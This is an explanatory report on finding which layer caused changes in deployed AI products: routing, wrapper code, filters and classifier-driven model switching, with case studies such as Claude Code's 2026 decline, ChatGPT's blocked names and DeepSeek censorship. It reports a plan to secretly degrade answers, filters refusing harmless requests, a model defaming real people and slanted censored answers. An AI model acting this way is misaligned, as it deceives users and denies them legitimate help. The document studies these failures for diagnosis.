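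Sticky routing, which sends related requests to the same server, breaks the assumption that requests are routed independently. If 0.8% of servers are faulty and all 373 requests go to the same one, the investigator has sampled only one server, so the chance of seeing the fault is 0.8% instead of 95%. Ten conversations, each tied to a randomly chosen server, give a chance of about 8%, however long they are. Even 373 separate conversations may be too few if the provider assigns servers by account instead of by conversation.

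Sticky routing can also cause false alarms. If last month's answers all came from one server and today's all came from another, the test may detect a real difference between the servers, and the tester may mistake it for a change over time. The p-value doesn't account for this, because shuffling treats every answer as an independent draw. Collecting each set over many conversations and times of day reduces the risk.

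### From an alarm to a layer

An alarm shows that something between the prompt and the answer changed, but not which part. Fine-tuning, reduced precision, a new system prompt and a routing error can all trigger an alarm. The size of the difference is weak evidence of the cause. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a hidden system prompt was much easier to detect than 8-bit weights, so a large difference makes 8-bit weights a less likely explanation.

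The direction of the difference can mislead. Dima and colleagues added a sentence to Llama 3's system prompt that called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" but also told it to ignore the description. The fictional book reviews it wrote became less positive, as they also did when the sentence called it the brightest and happiest instead. Someone who saw only the drop in tone could have guessed that the prompt had changed, but not which description it contained.

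Comparing hosts reveals more about the cause. If an open-weight model changes at one host but not at others, the cause is the host's precision, software, template, hidden instructions or choice of model, rather than the developer's published weights. If several unrelated models at the same host change in the same hour, shared software or hardware is a more likely cause than new weights for each model.

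When the weights are downloadable, the investigator can also prepare several local copies, for example at 16, 8 and 4 bits and with a plausible system prompt, and test the API against each. If the API's answers clearly differ from those of every copy except the 4-bit one, reduced precision becomes the leading explanation. A match only means that the test found no difference, so she should first check that it can tell her local copies apart.

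The billed token count may reveal a new system prompt. If a prompt containing only the letter "x" used to be billed as 8 input tokens and is now billed as 600, someone has probably added text to the context. An unchanged count is weaker evidence that nothing was added, because a provider may leave its own instructions out of the bill.

Individual log-probabilities can help distinguish a routing error from new weights. New weights on every server would shift the values in nearly all requests, whereas a routing error would shift them in only a minority. An average over ten requests would usually hide that minority, so the investigator has to look at each request separately. In one of the 37 suspected changes, at a host called Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change to the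 tokenizer.

An investigator studying a closed model has no local copy to compare it with, and perhaps only one or two other cloud providers that host it. She can still estimate when the change happened and look for a matching entry in a changelog. If there is none, she needs a test that varies one layer at a time, and many such tests require the company's help.

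## Wrapper code: routing, memory and context handling

When a product gives a bad answer and the bare API for the same model doesn't, possible causes include a system prompt like Grok's in May 2025 and the wrapper code, which makes several decisions before and after the model runs.

### Decisions before and after the model runs

One product name can cover several models, and a router in the wrapper selects one for each request. Some safety filters also pass a flagged request to a different model. Claude Code hands parts of a task to Haiku, a smaller model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that this happened more often than users expected, and that only the detailed logs showed it.

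The wrapper also sets how much the model reasons. Claude Code, for example, sends an effort setting with each request. More reasoning generally gives better answers but takes longer and costs more.

In a long conversation, the wrapper has to cut some of the text. Suppose the airline's assistant can send the model at most 4,000 tokens. The system prompt takes 1,000, the refund policy takes 2,500, and each exchange with the passenger adds 150. Three exchanges fit, for a total of 3,950. A fourth would bring the total to 4,100, so the code drops the oldest text after the system prompt, which is the refund policy. The assistant therefore answers "30 days" early in the conversation and "90 days" after the policy is dropped.

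Some wrappers instead replace old text with a summary, which is called compaction. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a compaction fault in Claude Code. When a command timed out after printing part of its output, the summary recorded the partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions started from the summary without any check, so the false result persisted even after the model version changed.

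An error in a stored memory can affect all of a user's conversations. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature had stored the writer's profession, city and birthday. If an airline's assistant wrongly stored that a passenger always buys flexible tickets, it could give her the wrong refund period for years while giving other passengers the right one.

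After the model requests actions, the wrapper decides which ones to carry out. Claude Code asks the user before running some commands. According to Anthropic's public changelog, one version stopped asking about certain commands that only read files. A change like this can let through an action the user would have refused, even though the model behaves as before.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

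In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic at first pointed to changes it had already announced in its changelog, and that some users felt "gaslit". On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three product changes, which affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

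On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog and made the setting more prominent in later versions, but most people left it at medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

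A change to Claude Code on March 26 was supposed to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. The API caches a processed copy of the conversation so that it doesn't have to process everything again, but the cache expires after a long break. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that resuming a 900,000-token session could then use up a significant part of a user's allowance. The new code was therefore meant to delete old reasoning once, when a session had been idle for over an hour.

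Because of a bug, it deleted old reasoning on every later turn as well. If a user took a long break after turn 10, the model should have had at least the reasoning from turns 10 to 19 at turn 20, but it had only the most recent block. The history still contained its edits and tool calls, but not the reasoning behind them. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

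The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the history from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The company fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt with the instruction "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and a limit of 100 words on final responses unless the task required more. The fault was in the system prompt, although it reached users through a new version of the wrapper.

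Anthropic later tested the prompt by removing lines, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say whether 3% means percentage points. If a model normally solves 70% of tasks, detecting a three-point drop 80% of the time takes roughly 3,700 independent runs with each prompt. With many evaluations, one could also show a drop by chance, though this is less likely when two models show the same drop.

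InfoQ describes a Reddit user who found brevity instructions still in the prompt after the announced removal. The user's script to counteract them improved the output, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five failures, so its success is weak evidence about the length limit.

Some users suspected that Anthropic's real aim was to save scarce computing capacity. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but it also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort and deleted reasoning both reduce the computation per request, whether the aim is speed or savings, so we can't infer the motive from the changes alone.

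### Why three changes looked like one decline

| Dates in 2026 | Active changes | Affected users |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium effort | Those who kept the default |
| March 26–April 6 | Medium effort and deleted reasoning | Those who kept the default or resumed an idle session |
| April 7–9 | Deleted reasoning | Those who resumed an idle session |
| April 10–15 | None | None |
| April 16–20 | Length limit | Anyone using an affected model |

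A user who always chose high effort and never resumed an old session would have noticed nothing until April 16, while one who kept the default and left sessions open overnight would have had trouble for five weeks, with new symptoms from late March. Together, their reports looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

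Internal tests showed that lower effort made results worse, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The length limit passed weeks of testing because the evaluations were too narrow.

The caching bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which short automated tests are unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One, on message queuing, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

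Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", are routine for some people. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 of his own and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new sessions. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

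The API was unaffected because all three faults were in what Claude Code put into its requests: the effort setting, an option that clears earlier reasoning, and the system prompt. Programmers who called the API directly set these themselves.

### An outside analysis of 6,852 sessions

In early April, before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo posted a detailed analysis of the decline on GitHub, from an account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traced to her. A copy of the text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), credits the writing to Claude Opus 4.6 and the data to an engineer named Ben. A Hacker News user who linked to the same benvanik account claimed authorship. The sessions were therefore probably Ben Vanik's, although the press attributes the analysis to Laurenzo.

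Claude Code saves each session, including its tool calls, to a file on the user's computer. The analysis covers 6,852 of these files and 234,760 tool calls, from January 30 to April 1. One of its measures is how many files the model read per edit.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30–February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13–March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
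| March 8–23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

These counts don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, and they are good evidence that the model worked differently on these projects. They broadly match the postmortem, since less reasoning could plausibly lead to more hasty edits, but the timing fits poorly. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The data end six days after the caching bug appeared and two weeks before the length limit.

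The user who claimed authorship also said he had been using maximum effort. If he had done so since before March 4, the lower default never applied to him. InfoQ considers the reported symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but at most two of those causes could have affected these sessions, and neither explains the decline in February.

Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, suggested a better candidate, adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to reason on each turn. Claude Code began using it on February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6. The date fits, but the weights changed at the same time, so the logs aren't enough to separate the effects of the two changes.

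The analysis itself gave reduced reasoning as the cause and linked it to another change, the disappearance of the model's reasoning text from the logs between March 5 and 12. Cherny replied that this affected only the display. The analysis had estimated the length of the hidden text from a signature attached to each block of reasoning, because signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.97 in 7,146 earlier blocks. On this estimate, the median length had fallen from 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February, before any text disappeared. But McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking* points out that the displayed text is only a summary. The correlation may therefore show how well signatures predict the length of summaries.

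Other parts of the analysis are weaker. A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced the model to keep working triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before, but Vanik built it in response to this behavior, so it may not have been running earlier. The user who claimed authorship also accused Anthropic of limiting reasoning according to server load, yet after March 8 the estimated reasoning was longer during working hours (589 characters) than off-peak (485).

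Vanik had also gone from running one to three simultaneous sessions in February to between five and ten or more in March. The comparison also depends on a small early sample, since the percentages in the table imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the last.

Neither the analysis nor the postmortem covers every fault. In a later comment, Cherny discussed five transcripts from a user running at high effort. On the turns where the model invented facts, such as a version number, it had produced no reasoning at all. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and recommended turning it off. One commenter found that this helped enormously, but the user who had sent the transcripts still got poor results. The postmortem doesn't mention the problem. The fault may depend on both the weights, which determine how much the model reasons in this mode, and the wrapper, which turns the mode on.

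### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over.

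OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router failed for part of launch day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes the same explanation. Altman didn't say where questions went during the failure, but sending them all to the fast model would have had this effect.

Suppose 30% of questions are hard. The reasoning model answers 90% of those correctly and the fast model 50%, while both answer 95% of the easy ones correctly. If the router sends every hard question to the reasoning model, the product answers 93.5% of all questions correctly. If it sends every question to the fast model, the figure falls to 81.5%, although neither model has changed. A tester who tried only easy questions would not detect the drop.

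ChatGPT's users couldn't easily tell which model had answered, and Altman promised to make this clearer. The API gave direct access to the reasoning model. If that model still answered hard questions well through the API, poor answers in ChatGPT would be more likely to come from the router or some other part of the product than from the model's weights.

A router can change a product's behavior even when it works as intended. OpenAI continuously trains its router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. Each round of training can move some questions from one model to another while the models' own weights stay fixed.

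### Gemini's rewritten image requests

A wrapper can also rewrite the user's request. In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and the app seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white men. Platformer attributed this to Gemini rewriting requests to make the pictures more diverse. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported more cautiously that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before sending a request to the image model.

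The practice had a reasonable purpose, which was to counteract the stereotypes that image models reproduce from their training data. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, for example, had usually drawn chief executives as white men, and in July 2022 OpenAI began inserting similar terms to correct this. Such rewriting uses the wrapper to compensate for a fault in the weights, and it can cause new errors when a request has only one historically accurate answer.

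After Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He writes that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but failed to account for cases that should not show a range, and that the model had also become far too cautious. He distinguishes the Gemini app from Imagen 2, the image model it was built on, but never mentions rewriting users' prompts. "Tuned" could refer to new instructions or to further training, so his account doesn't settle which layer was at fault.

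Some of the evidence for prompt rewriting was a description that Gemini gave a user, which Gemini could have invented. More convincingly, users reported that when they ended a request with "with a sign that says", words they had not typed appeared on the sign.

Some services now disclose the rewritten text. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, customers can't turn off rewriting for DALL-E 3 on its cloud service, but the API returns the rewritten request with the picture. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes a similar field containing the rewritten text for newer models. If the returned text adds an ethnicity to a request for a German soldier in 1943, the rewriting is at fault. If the text is faithful to the request but the picture is still wrong, the image model is the more likely cause. The investigator has to save the rewrite returned with the picture, because the same request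 can be rewritten differently next time.

### Session age, account and app version

A wrapper fault often depends on something that has no effect on the weights, such as how long a session has been open. A good way to test for one is to change only that factor.

| When the fault appears | Possible cause in the wrapper | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Late in a session or after a break | Deleted or summarized history | Ask again in a new session |
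| On one account | A stored memory, a usage limit or a trial feature | Ask from another account |
| After an app update | A new default setting | Ask in the previous version |
| Mainly on hard questions | The router or low reasoning effort | Choose the model or effort by hand |
| In the product but not the API | Any of these, or the system prompt | Add the product's settings to the API request one at a time |

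None of these signs is conclusive. A model may handle long contexts poorly even when the wrapper keeps everything, so a fault late in a session can come from the weights. Sending the full history through the API helps to distinguish a wrapper fault from a model fault. If the answer is then correct, the wrapper probably removed something the model needed. A fault on one account could also come from sticky routing to a bad server.

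Like the API comparison, trying the model in a different product can help show whether the wrapper is at fault. In a Hacker News discussion that includes a reply from bcherny, one person who used Claude models through another coding tool, pi, also found them unusable that spring. Another noticed the same bad habits through GitHub's Copilot. If they were right, Claude Code's wrapper can't explain the whole decline. But neither gave measurements, and people who have read hundreds of complaints may notice ordinary mistakes more.

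The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* argues that apparent declines in a model often come from changes in tools or infrastructure. The three Claude bugs of 2025 fit this pattern, but GPT-4o's flattery and OpenAI's goblins came at least partly from training. Companies explain only some of the declines users report, so the published cases are poor evidence of how often the wrapper is the cause.

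### Wrappers on the user's machine and on a server

Users can inspect much of Claude Code's wrapper because it runs on their own computers. They have session files, a version number and a public changelog, and they can record what the program sends and receives. The Vanik analysis used such recordings to confirm that the API was no longer returning any reasoning text. The same method could have exposed the caching bug, because after a long break Claude Code sent the option to clear old reasoning with every request.

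Even with local access, McCanna notes, users can log the inputs, outputs and actions but can't recover the reasoning itself. The user who claimed to have written the analysis warned that Claude Code deletes session files after 20 days by default, so many people had no earlier record to compare. Anthropic ran its message-queuing experiment on its servers, and a company could make a similar change for the public without releasing a new version of the app.

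The wrappers of ChatGPT and Gemini run mainly on company servers, so an outsider can't install last week's router or read the request that reached the image model unless the company discloses it. The public learned of the router failure because Altman announced it the next day. Gemini's rewriting was easier to guess because the added words showed up in the pictures. If a server deletes the paragraph with the 30-day rule, the passenger gets a fluent answer with no sign that a paragraph is missing.

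## Output filters

An output filter can delete a paragraph after the model has written it, much as a wrapper can delete one before the model receives it. Many products also run similar checks on requests and block some of them before the model writes anything. Either kind of check can spoil a correct answer or hide a bad one.

### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest filter is a fixed list of words or names. Code compares the text with the list and acts on any match. This takes little compute and is predictable, but it doesn't account for meaning. If an airline barred its assistant from naming its rival Delta, the filter would also block an answer about visiting the Okavango Delta.

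The other main kind is a trained classifier, a separate model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. Anthropic describes its own as smaller AI systems that detect requests for restricted biology work or harmful output. A classifier can take the surrounding words into account, so it might allow the Okavango answer. But it typically produces a score, and the company has to choose a threshold for blocking. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

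Because harmful requests are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier flags 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so 84% of the blocked requests are harmless.

The timing of the check affects what the user sees. If a check blocks the request before generation, the user sees a refusal instead of an answer. A check during streaming, when the product displays each word as the model writes it, can cut an answer off halfway. A check after completion can judge the whole answer, but the product must either make the user wait or take back text she has already read.

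An answer cut off partway can mislead. If the filter stops the airline's assistant after "You can claim a refund within 30 days", the passenger never sees the exceptions. Anthropic's guide *Refusals and fallback* tells programmers to discard any partial text that comes before a block.

### When a filter fails to fire

A filter can also miss text that it should have blocked. If the model writes a harmful statement with probability $w$ and the filter catches a share $c$ of such statements, users see one with probability

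$$P(\text{shown}) = w(1 - c)$$

Suppose 2% of a model's answers about a certain man falsely accuse him of a crime, and an output filter blocks 95% of those. Users then see the accusation in 0.1% of answers. If an update accidentally disables the filter, they see it in 2%, which is twenty times as often, although the weights have not changed.

An investigator who checks when users first saw the accusation would correctly suspect the update, which caused the filter to fail. But the model had been writing the accusation all along because of its weights. Restoring the filter would hide it again in that product, though other products built on the same model could still display it.

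### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that it stopped with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media described the same errors for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more names, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributed the stops to a hard-coded filter.

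A filter had stopped ChatGPT from completing responses that contained Hood's name since at least mid-2023. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. The filter was therefore probably added to block false statements that came from the weights.

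But complaints about defamation don't fully explain the list. Ars Technica also tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT wrote it normally. OpenAI didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about the names. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer, but didn't explain why. It lifted that block in early December.

A filter that blocks a name affects everyone who has that name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* includes the opening of a New York Times report about David Mayer, a theater professor in Manchester who had already suffered because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used his name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

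The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) called "entirely unaffected". This showed that OpenAI's models could write the names and that something specific to ChatGPT was involved. It didn't prove that a filter was responsible, because ChatGPT also has its own system prompt and sometimes its own version of the weights. The further evidence for a filter is that the chat stopped abruptly, since a model can write a refusal but can't close the chat.

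The AI Incident Database nevertheless describes the filters as "likely related to post-training interventions". If that means further training, the evidence is against it. The comparison couldn't show whether the model still made false claims about Hood, but anyone could have checked by asking about him through the API, where the name filter did not apply.

### DeepSeek's two layers of censorship

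In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights that was also available in DeepSeek's own app. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reported that DeepSeek's tool avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and deleted its own answers. The piece also cited a user's report that a copy running on a private computer repeated official positions.

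*DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) made an early comparison between the online R1 and a small version running on a MacBook, which differed in their weights as well as their filtering. The small version was a distilled model, a smaller model trained on R1's answers. It answered a question about Tiananmen, which seemed to place the censorship in the app alone, but the comparison couldn't show how the full R1 would behave without DeepSeek's app.

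Later studies tested the website, the official API and privately run weights. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 questions to five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They asked each question five times in English, five in simplified Chinese and five in traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the server. DeepSeek's site blocked 88 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once. About 62% of its 230 blocks came after the model had begun to answer.

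When a filter blocked a DeepSeek answer, the user sometimes saw the answer for a moment before an error message replaced it. The block was easier to identify in the recorded traffic, where a normal answer ended with a field that gave "stop" as the reason for finishing and a blocked one ended with "content_filter".

Checks on the question were very consistent, and four of the five services blocked the same questions every time. Checks on the answer gave more varied results. Across the services, only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered an output block did so in all five attempts. Results can vary this much even if the filter is consistent, because the model words its answer differently each time. If a forbidden phrase appears in 60% of the answers to a question, a perfectly consistent filter will block all five answers only $0.6^5$, or 8%, of the time.

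The filters also blocked harmless text. When Ablove and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen who the leader of China was, the traffic contained a plain answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about possibly inappropriate content.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) found that R1 still censors when run privately, without DeepSeek's filters. The paper's dataset contains 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, excluding any that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 answered 97.3% of them with stock statements favorable to China and refused the other 2.7%, in both cases skipping the reasoning it normally writes first. When R1 censors, then, it usually gives a slanted answer instead of a refusal, and a user might not recognize that as censorship. The percentages don't measure how often R1 censors political questions, because the dataset includes only prompts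 that it censored.

The API results are harder to assign to a layer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese about 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing. In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Training could have taught the model to drop the topic at that point, or a filter between the reasoning and the answer could have removed it. Qiu and colleagues note that DeepSeek didn't state in its technical report whether such a filter exists.

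| Where the model ran | What researchers saw | Likely layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website | Answers replaced by an error message | Output filter |
| DeepSeek's API | "Content Exists Risk" | Filter |
| DeepSeek's API | Empty replies | Filter or a server fault |
| DeepSeek's API | On-topic reasoning, then an answer without the topic | Weights or a hidden filter |
| A private computer | Stock statements and refusals | Weights |

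The studies' rates are not comparable because they used different questions and Ablove and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 instead of R1. The kinds of behavior can still be compared, and questions about Tiananmen show the effects of both layers. DeepSeek's website blocked a question in Chinese about the events of 1989 before the model wrote anything, and the privately run R1 refused to discuss the square's historical significance. On this subject, the website revealed only the filter and the private copy revealed only the behavior of the weights, so a tester needed both to find both layers. Removing either layer would have left the other in place.

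### Classifiers that switch the model

Some newer products pass flagged requests to a less capable model. The wrapper's router may also switch models, but it does so based on cost or difficulty. After a safety switch, the user gets a complete answer, but it may be worse for reasons unrelated to the weights of the model she chose.

OpenAI began doing this with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. A launch announcement quoted in a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, said only that the company planned to add notifications, so early users could be switched without being told. By late April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a notice in the product and a field in the API's logs that named the model. It also reported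 that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. A programmer who missed the notice might then think GPT-5.3-Codex had become worse at everything.

Anthropic's current documents describe fuller disclosure. Through the API, a blocked request returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually names a category, such as cyber or biology. The API switches to another model only if the programmer has enabled this, and the response names the model that answered. For about an hour after a switch, messages in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute. Those replies still name the correct model but lack the usual marker of a switch, so a program that checks only for the marker would miss them.

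In Anthropic's apps, switching is on by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users see a notice and a label on the answer, and that the app keeps using the substitute model until the user changes back. The classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so the filter can switch models because of text in the context that the user never typed. If a file triggered the switch, asking the same question in a new conversation without it might restore the original model.

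When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it initially planned to make answers worse, without telling the user, if a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the plan appeared on page 13 of the system card, the technical document published with the model. The listed methods included modifying the prompt and adjusting the model itself, so the safety classifier would have produced its effect through other layers.

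Critics objected that researchers could no longer trust their measurements of the model. The next day, Anthropic said it would visibly switch such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time.

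### How often filters block harmless requests

Companies' descriptions of false blocks are hard to compare because they use different denominators. OpenAI expected its cyber checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that is a share of all requests, most of which have nothing to do with security. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 for cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates, and says that a large fraction of biology questions with both helpful and harmful uses also trigger a fallback. A filter that affects very few requests overall can still make a product nearly useless to a virologist.

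Neither kind of figure separates correct blocks from mistakes. Anthropic reports "low volumes of false positives" in three categories, including biology, as of September 2026, but this describes a volume rather than a rate. Its safeguards were stricter at launch, when *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) called them "deliberately conservative". In Fable 5's first week, Understanding AI's writer asked "What is protein?" and lost access to the model for that answer. The same question soon worked normally.

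Qiu and colleagues measured false blocks directly by giving DeepSeek's API 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, and it blocked none. With so few topics, even a true rate of 14% would produce no blocks 5% of the time. Vaughan found dozens of complaints about false positives in Codex, but calculating a rate would also require the number of harmless requests that got through.

### Vanishing text, exact strings and fixed wording

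Text that appears and then vanishes is the strongest visible sign of an output filter. A model can only add tokens, so other code must have removed the words. A bug in the wrapper could also do this, but a filter is more likely if the text vanishes only on certain subjects. A field such as "content_filter" makes a filter nearly certain, if the company reports it accurately.

A response that stops at one exact string is also good evidence of an output filter. One of ChatGPT's messages in the David Mayer case, "There was an error generating a response", could have come from an ordinary server failure. But ChatGPT repeatedly stopped at the same few names while other names worked, which ruled that out. A glitch token in the weights can also cause trouble at a particular string, but it would usually produce strange text instead of an error, and it would do so through the API as well.

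Identical wording across refusals is weaker evidence of an output filter than it seems. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's website gave a refusal beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" 36 times, word for word. They attributed it to training because the traffic showed an ordinary completed answer. Naseh and colleagues published the same refusal from R1, which supports that explanation. Questions that drew such trained refusals from the services did so in only three of five attempts on average, so how consistently a question is refused may distinguish training from filters better than wording does. However, output filters also block inconsistently, so consistency works best for identifying filters that check the question.

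When a filter silently rewrites an answer or reroutes a request, the user gets fluent text with no error, and nothing disappears from the screen. A rewrite would show up only in a record of the text before and after the filter.

Statistical monitoring may also miss such a filter. A daily request containing only the letter "x" would never trigger a classifier for biology or cybersecurity, so its results would stay the same even if answers on those subjects got worse. An outsider would have to monitor answers on the restricted subjects, and even that would not reveal a filter already running when monitoring began.

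## Isolating the responsible layer when several interact

Some faults depend on two layers at once. For example, users see a false accusation only if the weights produce it and the output filter misses it. Anthropic's top-k bug reached users in August 2025 only after engineers removed the workaround that had hidden it. In such cases there may be no single responsible layer, but an investigator can still measure how the fault depends on each one.

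### Conditions for a controlled replay

Suppose the airline installs a new model and rewrites its system prompt in the same week, and its assistant then starts wrongly telling passengers that they have 90 days to claim a refund. The natural test is a controlled replay, in which an engineer takes a conversation that went wrong, restores the old prompt, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the wrong answer goes away.

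She has to replay the exact context that the model received, which can differ from what the passenger saw. The customer-service system in *CARE* stores each full request to the model, including the message history, instructions, tool definitions and generation settings, and separately records what the customer saw. The system also evaluates each answer against the company policy in force at the time, since an answer that was right in July may be wrong in August.

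A whole conversation is harder to replay than a single answer because if the old model looks up a different order at the third step, the recorded tool result for the fourth step no longer fits. CARE tests new versions of its model in a simulated delivery business, where an order changes only when somebody carries out a valid action or a scheduled event falls due. The company has not yet measured how closely this simulation matches real conversations.

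All the other layers have to stay at fixed versions. If a developer replaces the weights behind an API name between two runs, the engineer has changed a second layer without knowing it. CARE's simulation records the versions it uses and stops a test if one of them changes, instead of continuing with a substitute. An engineer who uses somebody else's servers can't hold every machine constant, so she should mix the old-prompt and new-prompt runs in random order. Otherwise a bad server on Tuesday could look like an effect of the prompt she tested that day.

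She also needs many runs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a developer who sees one failure may be unable to tell whether it came from a real defect, chance, a temporary condition in the environment, or a combination of these. Reproducing the failure requires controlling or recording the random choices, and they write that current testing tools give limited support for this.

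### Attribution in a customer-service system

CARE handles complaints for a food-delivery company in seven regions, where an in-house 31-billion-parameter model has been replacing GPT-5.4. Another company's model inspects CARE's conversations around the clock. When a review confirms a failure, the system looks for the cause and, where feasible, runs controlled replays that separately vary the model, the instructions, and the tools or surrounding code.

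Only failures attributed to the model become training examples. Engineers and other staff repair faulty instructions, tools and code themselves. If the replays can't isolate a cause, the failure is labeled as having several causes or an unknown one. This caution is useful because a model trained on failures caused by a broken tool, for example, would learn to work around the tool.

In one published case, a customer had paid for an order from one merchant, but the assistant reported on an older order from another. When the customer corrected it, the assistant acknowledged the correction but then displayed a card for the same wrong order. The tool that identifies orders was partly responsible because it kept returning the old one, but the model also relied on that result after the customer had named the right merchant.

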